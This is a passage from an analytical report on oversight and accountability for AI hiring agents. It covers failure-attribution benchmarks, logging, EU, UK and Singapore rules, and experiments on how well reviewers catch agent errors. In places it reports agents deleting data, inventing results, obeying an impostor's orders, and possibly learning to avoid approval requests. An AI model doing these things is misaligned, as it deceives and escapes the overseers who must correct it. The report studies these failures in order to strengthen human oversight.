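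Accuracy is much higher on failures that researchers created by inserting errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.9% step accuracy on Who&When Pro, a collection of 6,257 such failures, but 27.1% on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 91.4% on inserted errors and between 27% and 36% on two groups of natural ones. Duan and colleagues' method relies on little more than the words and letter sequences in each step, which suggests that inserted errors leave recognisable traces in the wording. Natural errors, such as accepting a plausible record about the wrong person, may not leave such traces.

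Mistakes in long tasks are also hard to locate. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in real agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The best results were 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use, although a small model trained for the job did better. They also found runs that passed their final test after the agent had deleted data or invented a result. A company that opens its logs only after a complaint would miss such cases.

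| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: best method on Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues: Who&When, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Opus 5, shorter Who&When logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Opus 5, longer Who&When logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Duan and colleagues: inserted errors | — | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues: natural failures | — | 27.1% |
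| Rahman and colleagues: best of six models, long runs | — | 26.8% to 32.3% |

The figures for agents can overstate how well a model understands a failure. Who&When logs involve only about four to six agents on average, so a model can name the right one while misunderstanding what happened. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer logs but the right step in only 6.9%. In a dispute between companies, a model could therefore identify the company at fault but be wrong about what it did.

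The answer also depends on what counts as the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake by an agent whose correction would have saved the application. That would be the service's false match, if the service counted as an agent. Chen and colleagues place the failure later if another component was supposed to catch the error, so they would choose the agent's missed check if the vendor had designed the agent to confirm identity. Rahman and colleagues do not judge tools' answers, and they count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had. These definitions make sense for developers who want to repair their own system, but they mean that none of the figures measures how well a model could divide responsibility between companies with separate logs. For now, an investigator can use a model's answer to decide where to start reading, but it is too unreliable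 to settle who was at fault.

### Why builders add records late

Some people who build these systems see logs mainly as something to consult after a failure. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had roles such as product manager or designer.

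Participants meant different things by transparency. Some wanted developers to see an agent's inner workings and the context behind each decision. Others wanted users to know what a tool could not do, or to see the agents' exchanges as a group chat or a diagram. One took it to mean open code that others could run to reproduce a result, and people concerned with compliance wanted to trace how an agent had used data. One record could not easily serve all these purposes. One participant complained that agents produce so much text that it is hard to follow what is going on.

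The "catch-22" in the title is that businesses need transparency before they can trust a system in the long run, but early customers first want proof that it works, so builders have little reason to spend time on transparency at that stage. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected", which is too late to record the event that went wrong. This is a good argument for a legal duty such as Article 12, which does not depend on customers asking for logs.

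The researchers interviewed only thirteen builders at one company, which is too narrow a sample to show how common these views are, and they studied opinions rather than logs. A candidate who was denied an interview would probably care less about seeing agents talk to each other than about finding the one record that led to her rejection.

### Privacy, trade secrets and stated reasons

A full log of the hiring agent's work would contain every applicant's CV and the criminal record of a man who never applied. If the vendor, the employer and the service each kept a copy to help trace the mistake, they would spread his data further. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, and it sets special limits on data about criminal convictions. Logs can also reveal trade secrets, such as the vendor's instructions to its agent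 or the service's matching method.

Companies can meet part of this objection by storing the sensitive content separately and keeping only a hash of it in the chained entry. They can then delete the content without breaking the chain. Because names are easy to guess, the software should add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the content. Afterwards, the log still shows that a search took place and when, but nobody can recover the result from it.

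Selective access would limit what each reader of the log can see. The candidate could see the data about her and their effect, the employer could see the agent's actions for its own vacancies, and only a regulator or an independent expert could see the vendor's instructions. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) offers some support for showing people less. Its method identifies the steps that contributed to the final result, then gives a model detailed records of those steps and a brief overview of the rest. It was slightly more accurate than the best competing method in each of four main tests while processing 66% to 90% less text. But it needed the whole log to choose those steps, so someone would still have to keep the full log.

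Independent custody addresses the risk that the company with the most to hide controls the evidence. A custodian that holds only hashes can reveal changes to a log without seeing personal data, but it cannot supply a log that a company deletes or withholds. If the custodian held encrypted copies, and a regulator or court could authorise their release, the background-check service could not block an investigation by withholding its logs. Holding copies would cost more and make the custodian an attractive target for thieves. For a hiring agent with a few regular suppliers, hashes of every entry and encrypted copies of the adverse records seem a reasonable compromise.

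Some of the builders whom Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted logs to explain why an agent chose a tool or reached a decision. An agent can write such an explanation, but this is more model-generated text and may not reflect what produced the decision. Zheng and colleagues found a related gap when they asked small models to locate failures. A simple classifier that read the internal activations of one model, Qwen 7B, found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. This shows that a model's answer can leave out relevant information the model has encoded, though not that the model used that information or would misreport its own motives.

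Investigators should treat an agent's stated reason as a record of what the model wrote. The software around the model should log inputs and tool calls, and keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its own memory files on an impostor's orders. An investigator can use the logged inputs to test the stated reason by rerunning the decision without the false record. If the agent then invites the candidate in nearly every run, the false record changed the decision, whatever explanation the agent gave. The test needs several runs because a model's output varies, and each run must use the original model version and instructions. The vendor should therefore check that its model provider will keep that version available for as long as applicants can complain.

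## What does the law require of human oversight when people see few of the steps?

People can use logs to explain a wrong rejection after someone complains, but by then the employer may have filled the post. Human oversight should prevent the harm by putting a person in a position to notice a problem and step in. This is difficult in the hiring example because recruiters see only what the agent reports.

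The two most important EU rules are Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Neither requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. However, an irreversible action may need approval in advance, because later oversight would be ineffective.

### What Article 14 asks of the vendor and the employer

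The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

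The vendor of the hiring agent could therefore program it to hold any rejection based on an adverse background record until a recruiter has reviewed it. The vendor could instead tell the employer, in the instructions for use, to have recruiters check such cases. The built-in hold is safer because it doesn't depend on the employer remembering to check.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". In a chain, each ability is limited where another company's system begins.

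| Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the hiring agent | What recruiters still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Recruiters know that the agent does not confirm whose record it has received | See how the service matches names |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen labels each record "unconfirmed" | Judge how weak a particular match was |
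| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Recruiters can see that a low ranking comes from the record, not the application | Find out why the service returned that record |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | A recruiter can cancel a rejection or reopen an application | Remove the false record from the service's files |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button freezes all unsent emails | Be sure that another company's sub-agent has stopped too |

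A stop button that works for one system can fail when several are involved. If the hiring agent has already handed a search to a sub-agent, halting the vendor's software would leave the search running, because the sub-agent's access token remains valid until it expires, unless the employer's server can cancel it. Recital 73, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override. A token that gives no permission to send rejections is one such constraint, and it binds a sub-agent as well as the agent that called it.

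As the deployer, the employer has a separate duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer would not comply by naming a junior recruiter who can see an alert but has to ask a manager before stopping the agent.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, published a commentary on Article 14 in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. The working environment is easy to neglect, but even a well-trained recruiter with full power to cancel rejections cannot oversee them effectively if her manager expects her to clear several hundred in a morning.

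### Does the Act require approval of each action?

The law does not require a person to approve every step. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, and it lists the abilities to monitor, interpret, override and stop it, but not approval of each output. The rule that oversight measures must match the system's level of autonomy also implies that some high-risk systems will act with more autonomy than others, which would hardly be possible if every step needed approval.

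Article 14(5) supports this reading because it requires confirmation before action for only one use, remote biometric identification. When such a system identifies someone, for example from camera footage, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Legislators could therefore have required advance approval in recruitment too, but they did not. The candidate lost her interview because she was mistaken for someone else. The two-person rule guards against that kind of mistake, but it does not protect her because the background-check service compared names, not faces.

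Some lawyers think oversight can be looser still. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, describes oversight that covers only a system's aggregate operation. In its example, a system decides on pay rises, and overseers check that the results respect a defined level of parity without analysing individual decisions. Such checks would help an employer see whether its hiring agent rejects too many applicants from one group, but would almost certainly miss a single applicant with another man's record. They also fit poorly with Article 14(4)(d), under which overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". This suggests that recruiters need access to individual cases, even if they do not look at all of them.

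The argument for letting agents act alone depends on the words "appropriate and proportionate", which also limit how far it goes. An overseer's power to reverse an output does not help once its effects are irreversible, and a stop button cannot bring back a payment or a deleted file. If oversight can only be effective before the action, Article 14(1) seems to require either approval at that point or a built-in rule that prevents the action. This is an interpretation. Article 14 does not mention irreversible actions, and no court has tested the point because the article does not yet apply to recruitment.

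An employer cannot recall a rejection email, but it can withdraw the decision until someone else has the job. That is a good enough reason to let the agent send rejections without approval only if someone is likely to discover a mistake in time. In the hiring example, nobody is likely to, because the recruiters have not read the record and the candidate does not know that it exists. The vendor and the employer could require approval for rejections that rely on an adverse record, which are probably a small share of the total. Recruiters could then leave ordinary rejections to the agent, as long as applicants had a simple way to ask for a second look.

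### When people should step in, and what they should check

Scholars disagree about when human oversight is most useful. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that much of it should happen before the agent acts. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would lose the time she hoped to save if she approved every reply, but she could miss a breach of confidentiality if she only reviewed general patterns afterwards. So she writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to her. After each period of work, she inspects the logs and revises the agenda.

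Managers already supervise human staff in much this way, by setting goals and reviewing results. But a human secretary learns from training and conversation what her employer cares about and, if asked, can say whether she understands why a task matters. Baum and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably do either, so its principal has to state the wider reasons for a task explicitly. They draw on a theory in which a system "tracks" a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A hiring agent might track the instruction to reject applicants with a fraud conviction but not the employer's reason for it, which is to avoid hiring people who have committed fraud. It would then reject an applicant who had been wrongly convicted.

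A rule that no adverse record counts until two personal details match would have sent her case to a recruiter. But such rules only help if someone foresees the problem. Baum and colleagues say the method can fail at several points, including the writing of the agenda, the agent's compliance with it and the later inspection, and they acknowledge that it can create an illusion of control. They consider it arguably consistent with Article 14. Since the article requires oversight while a system is in use, rules written beforehand could meet only part of the duty, and they present such rules as a supplement to intervention during the work.

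Fink puts more weight on giving people tasks they can do well. Leiden University reports her view that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, a claim that the experiments in the next section test. They can, however, listen to the people affected. Fink's research concerns public authorities, but the point also applies to hiring. A recruiter would learn more by phoning the candidate than by studying a plausible record. This kind of oversight depends on the candidate learning about the record, so it would work best if the agent had to show candidates any adverse record before rejecting them.

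The law does not choose between these approaches, and it says little about how good the oversight must be. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws fall short on this qualitative side. Much may therefore depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. The employer might pass a checklist by showing that it has a trained recruiter and a stop button, but that would not show whether the recruiter could have helped the candidate. To test that, a regulator could run a trial, slipping false records into her queue and counting how many she caught.

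### When software alone makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, so the rule covers a rejection that no recruiter has read.

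An employer can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment, because applicants may feel they cannot refuse. European data protection authorities accept in their guidance that automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives an exceptionally high number of applications. This reasoning would not obviously justify rejecting a promising candidate who had already reached the background check. An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

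A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a recruiter signs it. The same authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* also treats "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as central to deciding what counts as an automated decision under Article 22. The law firm's article discusses a 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Supervisor's report is not legally binding, but regulators and courts may well look to it.

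### How an upstream score can be the decision

In Case C-634/21, *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that Article 22 can also apply to a company earlier in the chain. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA about the score, but it declined to explain the weight of each factor, which it considered a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

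The Court disagreed and treated the score itself as the decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it.

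This reasoning matters more when the company downstream uses an agent. A loan officer may have other information and sometimes depart from a score, but an agent programmed to reject every applicant labelled "high risk" will do so each time, so it draws on the label as strongly as possible. The vendor's logs could show this. If the agent rejected 98 of the last 100 applicants with that label, and had advanced most of them before the label arrived, the employer could hardly claim that the label was one factor among many.

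If the background-check service had sent such a label about the candidate, it would probably have made an automated decision of its own under *SCHUFA*. It would need a legal ground for that decision and might have to offer her human intervention. An employee would then review the case at the service, where the mistake happened, and could compare dates of birth, which a recruiter who had only the label could not do. The employer would still have its own duties, because its agent's rejection would also be a decision with a significant effect.

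In the hiring example, however, the service returned a copied court record without a score or label, whereas *SCHUFA* concerned a prediction about a person's behaviour. The candidate could reply that the service's software concluded that she was the person with the conviction, and that the agent treated this conclusion as decisive. The Court's wish to avoid gaps in protection gives her argument some force, but the safer assumption is that only the employer made a decision under Article 22. She would then have a right to ask a recruiter to reconsider, and the recruiter would have to ask the service.

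### The rules in the United Kingdom and Singapore

UK law now permits more automated decisions than EU law but keeps a similar test for identifying them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the compliance company GLACIS. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Employers may generally make such decisions if they inform the person, let her comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention when she asks. Stricter limits apply to certain sensitive data, such as health data. These limits don't cover criminal records, although other rules restrict their use. A British employer that meets these conditions could therefore let its agent reject the candidate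 more easily than an EU employer could.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. Its findings would matter to the hiring example if the employer were a bank, because they cover firms' wider operations as well as their regulated business, as the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that manual review can become box-ticking and can give firms false comfort while problems with the model or its governance remain. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm that keeps relying on people to catch poor outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. The FCA also found that some firms had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them,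 although firms remain accountable for the AI services they outsource.

The FCA's examples create no new duties, but the rules behind them do bind financial firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes the examples as illustrative and notes that the firms the FCA regards as careful have clearly defined triggers for referring a matter to a person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the FCA said, in guidance on agents dated 24 November, that firms stay responsible when a third party supplies the agent and that it can fine those that break existing rules. The FCA's main concern, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale.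 A firm may find these actions hard to undo.

British financial firms still mostly use agents to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, though the respondents do not represent the whole sector. The Mills Review, a report for the FCA's board, predicts that people will give up more of the work over time. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* describes the review's five levels, in which the human goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver (who signs off key steps) and finally observer (who monitors the agent's work). The employer in the hiring example has gone straight to the last level for rejections, but its recruiters do not monitor the agent's work.

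Singapore gives the most direct answer to the question that Article 14 leaves open. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends that organisations require a person's approval before an agent takes high-stakes actions or irreversible ones, such as sending communications. An employer that followed it would have a recruiter approve the rejection email. The framework also advises organisations to train their overseers and audit whether the oversight works. It is voluntary, so ignoring it would not in itself break the law.

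| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Yes, for recruitment from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Yes, for recruitment from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by software alone, with exceptions | Yes, now |
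| UK data protection law | Information, a chance to object and human intervention | Yes, now |
| FCA's October 2026 findings | Meaningful review and clear triggers for it | No, but the underlying rules bind financial firms |
| Singapore's framework | Approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions | No |

### Nobody has to oversee the whole chain

Suppose it is 2028 and every company in the hiring example complies with these rules. The vendor has built in oversight measures, and the employer has appointed a trained recruiter to use them. If the background-check service runs a high-risk AI system, it has an overseer too. Each overseer sees only one side of the search, so the false record can pass from the service to the employer even if both overseers do their jobs properly. If the service uses an ordinary database, Article 14 does not require it to have an overseer.

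The gap arises because Article 14 applies to one high-risk system at a time. The gap is smaller when one vendor sells several agents that work together, because the Commission's draft guidelines would treat them as one system and the vendor would have to provide for oversight of the combination. But no provision described here requires anyone to oversee the hiring agent's hand-overs to or from an independent service or the candidate's assistant.

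Legally, it is largely enough for the employer's recruiter to oversee the outcome, because the employer is both the deployer and the controller. In practice, this risks what Fink calls setting the human up for failure, where someone is formally accountable for a decision but lacks the understanding or time to influence it. Fink is writing about civil servants, but a recruiter who must answer for a match she cannot inspect is in much the same position, and she may also take the blame when the match is wrong.

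The companies could close much of the gap by contract. They could name one person at the employer who is responsible for the result of the whole chain. The agreement that Article 25(4) will require between the vendor and the service could then give that person a contact at the service who must recheck a doubtful match within, say, two working days, while the agent holds the application. This would delay a few applications and take some of the service's staff time, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is to reject someone for another person's crime. The arrangement would not work for a service that the agent found by itself, because nobody there would have agreed to answer the recruiter's questions.

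### What the European standard may add

Companies hope to find more detail in prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 the draft had not yet entered public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, and its wording was confidential, so Nannini and colleagues described only its public scope, Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act. To save time, the European standards bodies had decided that six of the most delayed drafts could be published directly after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage.

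Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must address agents that carry out many steps without approval, because the article itself applies to them. They also identify a risk specific to agents: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may lead it to evade oversight. A model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to avoid the requests for approval that slow it down. A useful standard would therefore require the software around the model to enforce approvals. But Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

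Even a good standard would do little about the hand-over between companies, because it is meant to help providers meet the requirements for their own high-risk systems. It could specify when the vendor's agent should pause and what a recruiter needs to see, but it could not require an ordinary database service to employ someone to answer the recruiter's call.

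## How well do people catch errors when they supervise agents?

A recruiter who reviews the hiring agent's rejections has to notice the one based on another man's record, even though it looks just like the others and nearly all of those are fine. Langer (2026), reporting on a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, writes that overseers should detect malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, and intervene. In three recent experiments, people who supervised agents caught about 40% to 60% of the errors or unwanted actions that researchers showed them. The experiments were small and none tested hiring, but they give a fairly good idea of where supervision fails.

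### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A legal commentary on Mondaq describes automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, as a predictable response to a system that usually works. If an agent is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any particular output can feel irrational. Baum and colleagues add that attention drifts over time and anomalies start to look familiar. The Mondaq commentary concludes that better training cannot overcome the bias, but it offers no data. One experiment described below suggests that feedback can help.

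Unlike automation bias, approval fatigue develops through repetition, as people who must confirm one action after another get used to the prompts and begin to approve them without looking closely. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both call this a core vulnerability. A recruiter could show automation bias on her first morning because the record looks official, whereas fatigue would set in after a few hundred emails.

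In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner said they often approved an agent's requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". In the accompanying survey, 30.8% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and 70.1% paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Paying more attention to risky work is sensible if people can tell which work is risky, but the candidate's rejection would have looked routine.

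Some users switch off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice. Some reports fell into both groups. All the reports describe failures, so they cannot show how often approval prompts work.

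### Does oversight ask for something people do poorly?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they expect people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the people assigned to oversee them. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

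*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an overseer to be effective. She needs the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit her role. A recruiter might have the power to cancel a rejection but fail the other three conditions because she cannot see how weak the match was, is tired, and wants to clear her queue by lunchtime.

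The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because Green's evidence concerns people working under the conditions that institutions usually provide, while Sterz and colleagues describe conditions that institutions could provide instead. Whether an employer can provide all four at a reasonable cost remains in dispute. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a similar list for AI agents: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention.

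### Review as signal detection

Psychologists and engineers use signal detection theory to describe how well someone can pick out rare events. A reviewer either flags an action or lets it through, and the action is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible results. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful.

Suppose the hiring agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

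| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 7 hits | 3 misses |
| 990 harmless actions | about 50 false alarms | about 940 correct approvals |

The reviewer raises about 57 flags, and only 7 of them, roughly one in eight, are right. This is mostly because so few of the actions are harmful. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, 61% of the same reviewer's flags would be right, compared with about one in 72 if only one action were harmful.

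At 30 seconds per action, the review takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, or about 71 minutes for each harmful action she stops, not counting the time to investigate flags. That seems worthwhile if the harm is rejecting someone for another person's crime, but it would be a poor use of time if the harm were a badly formatted calendar entry.

Telling the reviewer to be stricter catches more harmful actions, but each additional catch brings more false alarms. The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for harmful ones, and that she flags everything above some threshold. The distance between the curves measures how well she can tell the two kinds of action apart, and for this reviewer it is about 2.17 standard deviations. If she moves her threshold and the distance stays the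 same, the results change as follows.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only strong suspicions | 5 of 10 | 15 | 1 in 4 |
| The reviewer above | 7 of 10 | 50 | 1 in 8 |
| Also flags weak suspicions | 9 of 10 | 186 | 1 in 22 |

Telling a reviewer to "be careful" makes them quicker to flag any action, so they catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. To catch more harm without more false alarms, they need evidence that better distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones, such as a note that the service matched on a name alone.

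### How people supervise a coding agent in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

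Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable and says that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, which is nearly double the 5% for new users but still leaves more than nine in ten uninterrupted. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

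None of this measures how many errors users caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The developer's own model, Claude, produced both the agent's behaviour and this classification of reasons. Counting interruptions also misses supervision that happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers and describes how they set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent.

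Anthropic also studied how other companies' agents used its models. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so a rejection email would probably count too. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which suggests that people supervise less as the work gets harder to check. But Anthropic could not see any review that happened later in its customers' systems.

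A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness unless we know how many actions the reviewer should have refused. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, treats a 93% approval rate as the headline number in the data on agent permissions. But the reviewer in the worked example approves about 94% of actions and still catches 70% of the harmful ones.

### Experiments with hidden errors

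Controlled experiments can measure how well people catch errors because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

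In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but often what they did could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, and misread it in five of those. Similarly, a recruiter could confirm that a rejection had the right name, job title and tone without testing what was wrong with it.

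Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each defect they fixed and 5.8 minutes on each one they didn't, but part of the longer time presumably went on the repair itself.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

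These rates are close to those of the reviewer in the worked example, but the base rate was far higher, at 7 in 18. If one action in a hundred were harmful, only about one refusal in eleven would be correct at the same rates. Participants spent about eight seconds on each action, so thirty seconds is generous for reading a short prompt, though probably not enough for checking a criminal record. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. If that action is excluded, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

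Another 35 participants first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the overreach that the assistant asked about. A third group of 44 saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Fewer prompts did not improve detection in either group, but a session of 18 actions is too short to show much about fatigue. Yan is the sole author, and the study had no formal ethics review. The rule-setting group also included people recruited after the initial random assignment.

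### Reviewing a finished task

An agent's user often sees only a result and a summary of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this situation, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. Microsoft developed the agent and employs most of the researchers.

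In the first study, participants used the agent to compare annual passes and day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, and got a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts the agent had estimated a child's price because it could not find one, and only three participants noticed. The second study tested different summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summary designs, but the participants' explanations support it. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

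For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary interface, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is usually considered small. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

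The new interface made participants faster on the errors they caught (g = −0.65), although the confidence interval includes zero. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (g = 0.85). These estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that judging a review screen by how quick and confident its users feel could be misleading.

### Where review improved results

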